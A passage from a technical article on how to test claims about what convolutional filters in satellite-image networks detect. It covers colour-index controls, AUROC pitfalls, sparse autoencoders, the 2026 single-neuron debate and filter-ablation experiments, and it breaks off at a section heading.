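All the controls so far use scenes in which colour and land cover mostly agree, but the most informative pixels are those where they disagree. For water, these include muddy water, water with sun glint, dark roofs and shadows. Some made-up reflectances show why these are hard to classify. The clear water in the earlier example had an NDWI of 0.5. Glint that adds 20 percentage points to both bands lowers this to 0.08, and muddy water that reflects 12% of green light and 13% of near-infrared has an NDWI of −0.04. A dark roof that reflects 5% of green and 4% of near-infrared has an NDWI of 0.11, which is higher than that of either the glinting or the muddy water.

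Testing a vegetation filter requires different examples, such as dry farmland, which is not green, and artificial turf, which is. Turf lacks the strong near-infrared reflection of living leaves, so a rule based on greenness is more likely to misclassify it than one based on NDVI. A town filter can be tested on orchards, which have many regular edges but no buildings, and on large warehouse roofs, which have few edges. Some regions already contain hard cases. Du and colleagues note that farmland and built-up land in Saitama often have similar colours, so a filter that separates the two there probably uses more than colour.

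The researcher should choose these pixels without looking at the filter's responses. One way is to take the pixels mapped as water with the lowest NDWI and the pixels mapped as land with the highest. A person then has to check them against sharper images, because the map is more likely to be wrong where it disagrees with the index. A hundred separate sites of each kind would make a useful test.

Editing the images can help show whether a filter responds to colour or texture. Converting an image to greyscale removes colour but keeps edges, while shuffling the pixels within small blocks keeps the colours but destroys fine texture. If a filter responds just as strongly to water after shuffling, its response does not depend on the water's fine texture. A weaker response is harder to interpret, because the training data included no shuffled or greyscale images and their unfamiliarity may itself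 change the response.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a network that takes red, green, blue and near-infrared bands, and has named filter 57 "water" based on images from one region. The AUROC scores below come from a second region. The untrained score is the average score of the best filter from each of 20 random networks. The hard pixels are muddy and glinting water (positives) and shadows and dark roofs (negatives).

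| | All pixels | Hard pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 57 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| NDWI | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Darkness | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Best untrained filter | 0.90 | 0.41 |

From the first column alone, the researcher could say that filter 57 responds to water in the second region, but not that it responds to more than colour, because NDWI does slightly better. Even the filter's lead over the untrained filters is small enough to need checking. The researcher can check it by resampling whole scenes at random many times and recomputing the difference each time.

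On the hard pixels, darkness scores below 0.5 because the shadows and roofs are mostly darker than the muddy and glinting water. Filter 57 still ranks water above land 80% of the time. The researcher can now say that neither darkness nor NDWI explains the filter's response, and that training contributed to it. The researcher still doesn't know what the filter uses instead, which could be smoothness, the shape of a shoreline or a more complex combination of the four bands.

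Other results would call for different captions. If filter 57 scored 0.62 on the hard pixels, close to NDWI, and near 0.5 within narrow bins of NDWI, "detects water by its colour" would be fair. A score of about 0.30 on the hard pixels would suggest that the filter detects darkness, whatever it scored on ordinary pixels. If the untrained filters also reached 0.94 and 0.80, the researcher could keep the name "water" but should drop the word "learned". If the network's ImageNet version already scored 0.80 on the hard pixels, training on photographs would explain the result. If darkness alone scored higher than the filter in both columns, there would be little reason to name the filter after water.

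### When a colour rule does detect water

Defenders of the usual captions can reasonably reply that "water filter" is an accurate and convenient name for any filter whose activation tracks water in all the images the network will be used on, however the filter does it. Remote-sensing specialists use NDWI to detect water, although it is only a formula with two bands, and a smoke alarm detects smoke even though steam can set it off. By the same reasoning, Maggiori and colleagues' green filter can count as a vegetation detector for their images of Forez.

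The reply succeeds if the caption is about a stated set of images. In cloudless images of flat farmland, "water" and "dark ground" may pick out the same pixels, so neither name is more correct for those images. In mountain images, the names pick out different pixels, because shadows are dark but aren't water. The label "open water in cloudless images of flat farmland" is clumsy, but it specifies which images the evidence covers. The reply also doesn't support the claim that training discovered something a simple formula lacks, which is often why such a figure seems worth publishing.

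Some colour rules are also more reliable than others. A filter that compares red with near-infrared, as NDVI does, responds to a physical property of living leaves. It should work better in a new place than a filter that responds to green, which would also activate on artificial turf.

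## Filters that respond to several kinds of land cover

A filter that finds water better than any colour rule may still respond just as strongly to something else. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and the Stanford filter whose captions list water, barren land and forest looks like one. A network can also spread one kind of land cover over many filters, so that none of them matches the whole class.

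### Signs in the images and the scores

A polysemantic filter is easy to spot if it responds equally strongly to each kind of land cover that activates it, because its top-activating images will be a mixture. But if its activation is 10 over lakes and 8 over forest, and the collection has plenty of lakes, the top 25 images will all show lakes. The forests rank lower, so a figure will show them only if it includes images from the whole range of activations.

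When a class is spread over many filters, each filter's top images are consistent but cover only part of the class. For water, one filter's top images might all be muddy rivers and another's all clear lakes.

AUROC scores can make a filter that responds to several kinds of land cover look specific to one. Suppose a scene of one million pixels has 200,000 pixels of water, 300,000 of forest and 500,000 of other land, and a filter responds equally to all the water and forest and to nothing else. Each water pixel has a higher activation than the 500,000 other pixels and ties with the 300,000 forest pixels, with each tie counting as half. The AUROC for water is therefore 650,000/800,000, or 0.81, and the same calculation gives 0.86 for forest. A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring class would call this a forest filter. Scoring water against forest alone gives 0.5, which shows that the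 filter doesn't distinguish between them.

For a filter that is simply on or off, the AUROC depends on the share *p* of the class's pixels where it is on and the share *q* of all other pixels where it is on:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p-q}{2}$$

If four filters each respond to a different quarter of the water and never to land, each has *p* = 0.25, *q* = 0 and an AUROC of only 0.625. Adding their activation maps gives a water map with an AUROC of 1. The network may therefore have learned about water even if every filter scores poorly on its own.

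### Combining two filters

Two polysemantic filters can together separate classes that neither separates alone. The responses in this table are invented.

| Ground | Filter A | Filter B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit lake | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Shaded lake | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Conifer forest | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Broadleaf forest | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Farmland | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Filters A and B both respond to water and forest but not to farmland. Each filter's activation is higher for the sunlit lake than for either forest and lower for the shaded lake than for either forest, so its AUROC for water against forest is 0.5. Subtracting B's activation from A's gives 1 for both lakes and −1 for both forests, which separates water from forest perfectly.

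In a space with one axis per filter, a weight of +1 on filter A and −1 on filter B defines a direction that lies along neither axis. The next layer can use this direction as easily as it can use a single filter. When Bau and colleagues rotated such a space, single filters matched far more classes than random directions did, but the best direction for a given class may still combine filters.

Superposition is one possible reason a filter responds to several kinds of land cover. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes this hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more concepts than it has filters by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In a plane, for instance, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. With three directions spaced 120 degrees apart, a response of 1 along one also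 reads as −0.5 along each of the others. This overlap does little harm if the concepts seldom occur together.

However, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that filters can mix concepts even when there are enough filters for each concept to have its own, because the concepts' directions may be at right angles to one another without lining up with individual filters. In the table above, for example, the two filters together encode two pieces of information, the overall strength of the response and whether the ground is water or forest.

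### Finding a direction from examples

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to find such directions. To find one for water, a researcher collects images of water and a set of random images, runs both through the network up to a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier on the layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector is the list of weights the classifier learns, one for each activation.

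Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, replaced the classifier with a simple average. If *g*(*x*) is the layer's output for image *x*, *D* is the set of concept images and *μ* is the mean output over the concept and random images together, the vector is

$$v \;\propto\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(g(x)-\mu\big)$$

This vector points from the mean of the random images towards the mean of the concept images. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it gave results similar to the usual classifier's and was on average 46 times faster to compute.

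In the table, the two lakes have a mean of (5.5, 4.5) and the two forests a mean of (4.5, 5.5). If the lakes are the concept images and the forests are the random ones, the difference is (1, −1), which is exactly the direction that separates them. But if the random sample contains only the broadleaf forest, the difference is (−0.5, −2.5), and weighting the filters this way gives an AUROC of 0.5. With only the conifer forest, the difference is (2.5, 0.5), which also gives an AUROC of 0.5. Filter A counts against water in the first of these two cases and for water in the second.

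Such disagreements shrink with more random images. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical spread. They saw the same decline in a ResNet-50 with vectors for stripes, zigzags and dots, each computed in ten independent runs.

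Researchers often use the vector to compute a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how often a concept pushes the network towards a given class, where 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that the score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. It can remain unstable even with very many random images if the prediction for some images does not respond to the concept at all. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive how much averaging over several runs reduces this instability.

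Using more random images doesn't remove all the variation in a concept's vector. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that the vector also changes with the layer, the collection that supplies the examples, and the concept's position in the picture. Position matters because the vector can have a separate weight for every cell of every activation map. Schmalwasser and colleagues count 100,352 values after the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, which is 2,048 filters times 49 positions. A vector learned from lakes in the middle of the image may fit badly when a lake lies at the edge. Averaging each activation map before learning the vector leaves one weight per filter and removes this problem, though it favours concepts that fill the frame.

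A concept activation vector needs the same controls as a filter, including a separate test region and an untrained network. A classifier with thousands of weights and only about a hundred example images can separate the two sets by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists such classifiers and sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

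### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to choose a concept before they can find its concept activation vector, but they can use a sparse autoencoder to search for useful directions without labels. This second, smaller model is trained to represent the original network's internal values at one position with a few active features from a large dictionary, and to reconstruct the original values from those features.

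Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how this works with a convolutional network. The network, a ConvNeXt-Tiny, classifies photographs of aircraft. Its last stage has 768 filters with maps of 7 by 7 cells, so each photograph supplies 49 lists of 768 numbers. For one such list *x*, the sparse autoencoder computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

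Here *z* holds the activations of 8,192 features, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Each column of the decoder matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> is one feature's direction in the space of filters. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{mean}\big((x-\hat{x})^2\big)+\lambda\,\text{mean}\big(|z|\big)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activations, so most features stay at zero at any position. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

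For the two filters in the table, a dictionary of three features is enough:

$$z_1=\text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{A+B}{2}\Big),\qquad z_2=\text{ReLU}(A-B),\qquad z_3=\text{ReLU}(B-A)$$

The sunlit lake becomes (8.5, 1, 0) and the conifer forest (3.5, 0, 1). The decoder recovers both filters exactly, because A is *z*₁ + (*z*₂ − *z*₃)/2 and B is *z*₁ − (*z*₂ − *z*₃)/2. Feature 2 is active only on water and feature 3 only on forest. However, training is not guaranteed to find this dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams cite several studies in which different training runs produced different dictionaries.

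Sharma's features explained 99.8% of the variance in the network's values, and several matched parts of aircraft, such as the struts between a biplane's wings. Others still responded to more than one part. One was active only on the Boeing 737, mainly for the rear landing gear but also for the area around the engine. Sharma chose these few from the 8,192 features partly because they were easy to interpret.

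### Satellite embeddings

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how many kinds of ground each feature matched. They worked with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model uses to summarise each place. AlphaEarth gives 64 numbers for each ten-metre pixel and Tessera gives 128. They sampled 210,000 patches of land worldwide, each 640 metres square, and used about 100,000 for training and 100,000 for testing.

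AlphaEarth and Tessera are both built on attention, which weighs how relevant different positions or dates are to one another, and their embeddings are final outputs rather than filter responses. Their results therefore apply to convolutional filters only by analogy. An appendix provides more direct evidence by repeating the count on MMEarth, a convolutional satellite network that produces 320 numbers for each 80-metre cell.

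Most of the results for AlphaEarth come from a "Matryoshka" sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, an average of 16 of which are active per pixel. It reaches that average by keeping only the largest activations rather than adding a sparsity penalty. The first 205 features must also reconstruct the embedding on their own, which encourages them to cover broad patterns.

To see what each feature responds to, Benson and colleagues used 14 categorical reference maps, with resolutions from one metre for roads to 500 metres for the coarsest land cover. They sorted the maps' classes into 20 concept groups, including water, forest, cropland, soils and landforms such as valleys. For each feature and class, they computed the AUROC on up to 2,500 pixels of the class and the same number of other pixels. They counted a score of 0.35 as 0.65, because a feature with consistently low values on a class also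 helps distinguish that class. They called a feature aligned with a group if its score reached 0.65 for at least one class in the group.

The controls were sparse autoencoders with a dictionary of random directions that stayed frozen during training. Only the encoder, which determines which features activate, was trained.

| | AlphaEarth | Tessera | MMEarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of groups per raw dimension | 12 | 9 | 6 |
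| Trained features aligned with at most one group | 88% | 93% | 98% |
| Frozen-dictionary features aligned with at most one group | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Variance explained, trained dictionary | 97% | 91% | 81% |
| Variance explained, frozen dictionary | 78% | 53% | 64% |

(The trained results are for Matryoshka features in the first two columns. The MMEarth results use a simpler variant with 4,096 features, of which about 80 are active on each cell.)

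The 88% for AlphaEarth combines the 8% of trained features that align with exactly one group and the 80% that align with none. A feature in that 80% may respond to something the maps leave out, to a small part of one class, or to nothing a person could name. Benson and colleagues say that such a feature has not been shown to have a single meaning.

The median raw dimension aligns with 12 groups, but it doesn't necessarily have 12 unrelated meanings. Half of AlphaEarth's raw dimensions have a correlation length of 1,240 kilometres or more, so they vary mainly between distant regions. A dimension whose value simply increased from the equator to the poles could align with snow, rainforest and savanna at once. Some groups also occur in the same places, as peat soils and wetlands do.

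### What sparsity does without training

The frozen dictionary scores as well as the trained one because the count depends mostly on how rarely each feature is active. With 16 of 1,024 features active per pixel, an average feature is active on 1.6% of pixels. By the earlier formula, a feature that is never active outside a class must be active on at least 30% of the class's pixels to reach 0.65. A feature active on 1.6% of all pixels can do this only if the class covers at most about 5% of all pixels. Most features therefore align with no group, and few can align with several, regardless of their directions.

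The rule also misses rare but accurate features. A feature that is active on a tenth of all water and never on land has an AUROC of only 0.55, so the rule classes it as aligned with nothing, the same as a random feature active on scattered pixels all over the world.

Sparse features are also worse detectors than raw dimensions. For 13 of the groups, Benson and colleagues picked the most specific sparse feature and the most specific raw dimension. The raw dimensions separated their own group from other pixels with an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.75 for the sparse features. A feature that is never active outside its group must still be active on half of the group's pixels to reach 0.75. However, the selected raw dimensions aligned with a median of eight groups each. Someone who only wants to find water may do better with a raw dimension, but its responses will be harder to interpret.

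Training makes the reconstruction much more accurate. With 16 active features on AlphaEarth, the best trained dictionary left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen one. Training also improved class coverage somewhat. At a lower cut-off of 0.60, 140 of 159 map classes had at least one matching feature in the trained dictionary, compared with 129 in the frozen dictionary, though 151 had a match among the raw dimensions.

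A sparse autoencoder can spread one class over several features. Benson and colleagues show three features for woody vegetation, one active mainly in the wet tropics, one in dry savanna and one in northern conifer forest. These features may record where a forest is rather than what type of forest it is. When the researchers divided forest patches among such features, the resulting groups matched maps of biomes and natural vegetation no better than random compact regions of the same sizes did.

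The frozen dictionary had features just as concentrated in the three climates as the trained ones. But the trained features covered more of each climate's range and varied more within a patch, which suggests that learning the dictionary had some benefit that the count doesn't measure.

Benson and colleagues also tried using sparse features to detect when a model is applied to places unlike its training data. They ranked places by how far their features were from those of the training data, and compared this ranking with the model's errors. For predictions of tree height from AlphaEarth, sparse features ranked the errors better than the raw embedding in 77 of 88 tests, but an untrained random sparse code improved the ranking by as much. For elevation, sparse features did not help.

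In MMEarth, all 320 raw dimensions aligned with at least one group, and almost all aligned with more than one. By this measure, mixed responses are normal in the output of at least one convolutional satellite network. A sparse autoencoder trained on this output produced fewer recognisable features than a frozen dictionary, with 265 features aligned with some group compared with 473. A study that shows a sparse feature tracing a river should therefore also show the best river feature from a frozen dictionary.

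### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers believed that single neurons or filters responded to too many different things to be studied directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rested on misread evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence in studies of InceptionV1, an early convolutional network for recognising objects in photographs.

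The best-known example from InceptionV1 is a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape they share.

Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99 and 100%. Among networks that varied 300-fold in size, the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that responded to unrelated things.

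Most of the other evidence for this view comes from language models. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately, but noted that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse-autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates, although some are polysemantic.

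*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reports work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic on both what activates a language model's neurons and what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That does not rule out a neuron contributing different concepts on different occasions.

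Critics question how much this evidence proves. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token, roughly a word or part of a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Thousands of neurons may be hard to follow at once, even if each one is clear.

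InceptionV1 and its retrained versions are the only convolutional networks in this dispute, and they learned from photographs. Their results make it plausible that a modern satellite network has cleaner filters than the older design Xie and colleagues used, but the MMEarth count suggests the opposite. Cammarata judged whether a neuron's strong responses make sense together, while Benson and colleagues counted matches with map classes over all responses. A filter for dark, smooth ground could therefore count as a single clear concept on the first measure and align with several groups on the second.

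Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. If satellite filters behave the same way, a name that fits only the top 3% of a filter's responses could still describe much of what the filter contributes. But in a region where water covers 20% of the ground, that name could not describe how the filter responds to most of the water.

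The V-shape explanation also suggests a test for mixed filters such as the one in the Stanford study. If that filter responds to large, dark, even surfaces, it should also respond to a big asphalt car park or a solar farm, but respond less to a lake covered in bright ripples. A researcher who found both results could replace the list of water, barren land and forest with a single description.

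## Testing whether the prediction depends on a filter

Even a filter with one clear meaning may have no influence on the network's prediction. Jean and colleagues made a causal claim when they wrote in *Science* that their network had learned that features such as roads are useful for estimating night-time brightness. This claim holds for the road filter only if training on night lights created or strengthened the filter and the filter makes the network's estimates more accurate. Comparing the network before and after that training can test the first condition, but testing the second requires an experiment on the filter itself.

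### A perfect road filter that does nothing

If the next layer's weights on the road filter are all close to zero, the rest of the network receives almost nothing from the filter, even if it traces every road perfectly. Training doesn't automatically remove such a filter. In the Stanford network, it could be left over from the earlier training on photographs.

A filter can also have a backup. Suppose filters A and B both give 1 on roads and 0 elsewhere, and the later layers compute

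$$y=\text{ReLU}(A+B)-\text{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

On a road, *y* is 2 − 1 = 1. If either A or B is switched off alone, *y* is 1 − 0 = 1, so it doesn't change. It falls to 0 only when both are off. A researcher who tested one filter at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the pair.

Filters can also influence predictions without improving them. A road filter might make a network overestimate the brightness of empty desert highways, and the estimates there would improve if the filter were removed. It therefore helps to record both how much the predictions change and whether they get worse.

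### Switching filters off

The simplest ablation sets a filter's activation map to zero at every position and runs the network on test images without retraining it. This is a fairly natural change for a filter that already outputs zero over most ground. But suppose a filter's response always lies between 5.9 and 6.1, and the next layer gives it a weight of 0.5. Setting the response to zero lowers the next layer's sum by about 3 in every image, which never happened during training. The predictions may become much less accurate even though the filter carried almost no information. Replacing the response with its average of 6 would change the sum by at most 0.05.

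Replacing a filter's map with its average can also mislead. A road filter that gives 10 in 2% of cells and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.2, so this replacement adds a weak road signal everywhere, even over lakes. Another option is to use the filter's map from a randomly chosen image, similar to how some methods that Höhl and colleagues review shuffle a model's inputs. The values are then realistic, but the new map may show a road where every other filter indicates forest. If all three replacements give similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the flaws of any one of them.

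Removing a single filter may have little effect if other filters can compensate for it. To test for this, the researcher can remove a group of filters together, such as all those whose activation maps correlate with a road map. Removing more filters usually does more damage regardless of what they respond to, so the researcher should compare the result with the effect of removing random groups of the same size.

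The random filters also need to be about as strong as the ones under test. Removing a filter that is nearly always zero does little harm, and almost any filter would look important beside it. If *A<sub>k</sub>* is the activation map of filter *k*, *a<sub>k</sub>* the replacement value and *W<sub>k</sub>* the next layer's weights on the filter, one reasonable measure of strength is

$$s_k=\lVert W_k\rVert\,\sqrt{\text{mean}\big((A_k-a_k)^2\big)}$$

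This estimates how much the replacement disturbs the next layer. Rescaling a filter's responses and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate leaves *s<sub>k</sub>* unchanged.

### Ski resorts without snow filters

In the best-known removal experiment, published in 2020, Bau and colleagues removed filters from a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set filters in its last convolutional layer, which has 512, to zero without retraining. They then measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, a task where guessing scores 50%. They ranked the filters on the training images and measured the effect of removing groups on separate images, so that chance in the ranking would not inflate the results.

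| Filters removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important filters for a scene reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

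The right-hand column shows how overall accuracy can hide a large effect. One in 365 test photographs shows a ski resort, so misclassifying them all would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. Similarly, a satellite network could depend on one filter to recognise airports, and removing that filter would barely change its overall accuracy.

Bau and colleagues chose these filters by how much damage removing them caused, so the experiment shows that the filters the ski-resort prediction depends on have sensible names, but not that any filter with a sensible name matters to the prediction. They also compared the most important filters with the least important ones, not with random filters of equal strength.

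In another experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches, they chose filters by the object each one matched. Removing the 20 filters that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures and left the buildings intact. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other filters must also help produce trees. Forcing 20 door filters to respond strongly often added a door to a building, but almost never to a tree or the sky.

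In a similar test on a satellite network, a researcher would artificially activate the road filter in images without roads and check whether the brightness estimate rises. The door results suggest that the effect could depend on where in the image the researcher activates the filter.

### Damage and retraining

Networks for aerial images may have to work in harsh conditions where they are hard to repair. Vasu (2018), in *Visualizing Resiliency Of Deep Convolutional Network Interpretations*, simulated damage by setting weights to zero at different levels of these networks, using the AID and UC Merced datasets. Vasu compared the activation maps before and after the damage, then retrained the undamaged weights to see whether the lost responses returned. A follow-up, *Visualizing the Resilience of Deep Convolutional Network Interpretations* (Vasu and Savakis, 2019), reports that retraining helped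 a damaged ResNet50 recover its performance.

Such recovery provides little evidence of what the damaged weights did before. Retraining lets the remaining filters compensate, so a network may recover fully from losing a filter it had relied on heavily. Bau and colleagues note that studies of network compression have removed many filters and restored overall accuracy in this way. To find out whether the existing network uses a filter, the researcher has to measure the predictions before any retraining. If the network did not recover after retraining, that would suggest that the remaining filters could not easily replace what it had lost.

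Damaging weights is also less selective than switching off a single filter's output. Zeroing weights in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so a road filter in a later layer may stop responding even though its own weights are intact.

### Covering the road instead of the filter

The researcher can also change the image instead of the network, for example by covering all the road pixels. However, a grey strip in place of a road still looks like a road, and filling a lake with zeros makes it darker in the near-infrared, where water is already dark. Copying texture from the neighbouring ground is usually better than using a plain fill. As a control, the researcher can make an edit of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image.

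Land-cover types that occur together make the results harder to interpret. Houses, verges and street trees line many roads, and a blurred or badly aligned edit to remove the road will remove some of them too. Even a clean edit may create a scene unlike any in the training data, such as two rows of houses with only grass between them. Höhl and colleagues describe the same difficulty with partial dependence plots, which vary one input while holding the others fixed and so assume that the inputs are independent. Painting out the road and the houses separately, and then together, shows whether either has an effect without the other.

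Painting out the road tests whether the prediction depends on the road, but many filters may respond to it. To connect the effect to one filter, the researcher can paint out the road and then restore that filter's original activation map. Suppose painting out the road lowers the brightness estimate from 0.60 to 0.50, and restoring the map raises it to 0.58. Restoring that one map then recovers four-fifths of the road's effect. Restoring the map of a random filter of equal strength should recover much less.

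### Wilderness in northern Europe

Stomberg, Weber and colleagues (2021) used related methods in *Jungle-Net* to study what makes land look wild in Sentinel-2 images. They trained a network that first condenses each image into two full-size activation maps, then classifies the image from those maps alone. They sorted the pixels into three groups by their values in the two maps and named the groups "water & man-made", "forest" and "wasteland". They then set both maps to zero wherever one group occurred and recorded how the class scores changed.

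In images of non-wilderness, removing "water & man-made" shifted the scores towards wilderness and sometimes reversed the classification. Removing "forest" had a similar effect. Removing "wasteland" from images of wilderness shifted the scores away from wilderness, but by a smaller amount.

These results show that the classifier uses the two maps, but they don't isolate water, because the same group includes buildings, rock and sand. Stomberg and colleagues also used three groups partly because this gave clear effects on the test images, and they did not compare the groups with random areas of equal size.

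*Exploring Wilderness Characteristics Using Explainable Machine Learning in Satellite Imagery* (Stomberg, Stone and colleagues, 2022) refined the method using 23,919 images of Norway, Sweden and Finland. The new network had three activation maps and correctly classified 99.7% of test images as protected or human-dominated land. During training, the researchers randomly set some activations to zero to teach the classifier to treat zero as neutral, which reduces the problem of unnatural inputs.

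Each pixel has three activation values, which define a point in a three-dimensional space. Stomberg and colleagues moved a small cube through this space, set all the activations inside it to zero, and measured the change in the wilderness score. If *ŷ* is the original score, *ŷ*<sub>occ</sub> the score after the change and *n* the number of affected pixels in an image, the sensitivity is

$$\eta=-\,\text{mean}\left(\frac{\hat{y}_{\text{occ}}-\hat{y}}{n}\right)$$

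The average covers the training images. A positive value means that this kind of ground raises the wilderness score. One cube had a sensitivity of −0.000002, so removing 10,000 such pixels, or one square kilometre, would raise the score by about 0.02 if the effects were additive.

Water was mostly neutral, and the network did not distinguish reservoirs from natural lakes. This makes sense because water covered similar shares of the protected land (3.8%) and the human-dominated land (5.0%) in the data, so it was little help in telling them apart. A filter in this network could therefore map lakes accurately but contribute almost nothing to the score.

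The results for roads are the most relevant to the claim in *Science*. Some roads lowered the wilderness score and others did not, regardless of their size or whether they were paved or gravel. Power lines, which are also long and narrow, generally had no effect. Stomberg and colleagues concluded that the network probably responds to altered vegetation beside roads, not to the roads themselves. That would explain why only some roads lowered the score, but they inferred it from inspecting maps and did not paint out roads or verges separately. The first half of the network also combines information from neighbouring pixels, so the activations over a verge may contain information about the road next to it.

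The Stanford network might well behave differently, because its images had pixels about 2.4 metres wide instead of ten, and lit roads are an obvious clue to night-time brightness.

Emam, Stomberg and Roscher (2023), in *Leveraging Activation Maximization and Generative Adversarial Training to Recognize and Explain Patterns*, tried to avoid crude edits. They trained one image generator to raise a network's naturalness score and another to lower it, while keeping the images realistic and close to the original. In one example, the generators turned an image with a score of 0.91 into versions scoring 0.96 and 0.84. The places where the two versions differed most were meant to show what the score depended on.

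These places overlapped with wetlands and bare land with an average IoU of 93.2%, compared with 69.1% for a map made by covering parts of the image. Emam and colleagues took this as validation, since experts associate such land with naturalness in the region. But the score measures agreement with experts, so if the network relied on something else, a map that correctly showed this would get a low score.

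Realistic edits can also change a prediction for reasons people can't see. Bau and colleagues made a classifier label a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom by changing its pixels imperceptibly. Among the generated satellite images, the higher-scoring versions had more green and the lower-scoring ones had more blue. A better test of whether wetlands affect the score would edit only the wetlands and compare the results with those of equally large colour changes elsewhere.

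*Confidence-Filtered Relevance (CFR)* (2025) continues this research on naturalness by tracing the score back to pixels and land-cover classes at different levels of model confidence. It does this without removing any filter.

### Features that look meaningful but change nothing

Recent work on sparse autoencoders shows that changing an image and changing a feature can have very different effects. Sharma tested eight features of the aircraft classifier, including those for landing gear and windows, on the 50 image patches that activated each most strongly. Blurring the patch and its immediate surroundings lowered the raw score for the correct aircraft by 4.5 on average, against 1.1 for blurring a random region of the same photograph. The predicted aircraft changed in 22% of cases, against 4.5% for random regions.

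Switching off the feature itself across the whole image lowered the score by only 0.1 and never changed the predicted aircraft. Switching off a random feature had almost no effect, so the chosen features contributed something. Later filters have little opportunity to compensate, because only averaging and the classifier layers follow this point in the network. The more likely explanation is that the blurred region, which can cover nine of the 49 cells, contains evidence for many features at once. However, the eight features were hand-picked, and switching off groups of related features might have had a larger effect.

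In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found features that had no effect when switched off. Bal built a small artificial network whose 22 well-represented features were known in advance, then trained sparse autoencoders to recover them. A common test counts a feature as recovered if its direction in the dictionary closely matches the true one. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 recovered features never became active when the true feature was present, so switching them off changed nothing. The same was true of two of the 22 in a well-trained autoencoder, and of one of the seven features that Bal could match to a concept in the language model GPT-2 small.

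Some of these inactive features still changed the network's output in the intended way when Bal forced them on. Forcing a feature on can therefore change a prediction even if that feature never affects predictions in ordinary use.

A filter with a genuine activation map cannot fail in quite this way, because the map shows that it responds. Bal's result matters more for directions that researchers identify by their geometry alone. Sharma's features are closer to the usual case in satellite studies, because they responded to recognisable parts of the image but each had little effect on its own.

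### A road filter and fifty random ones

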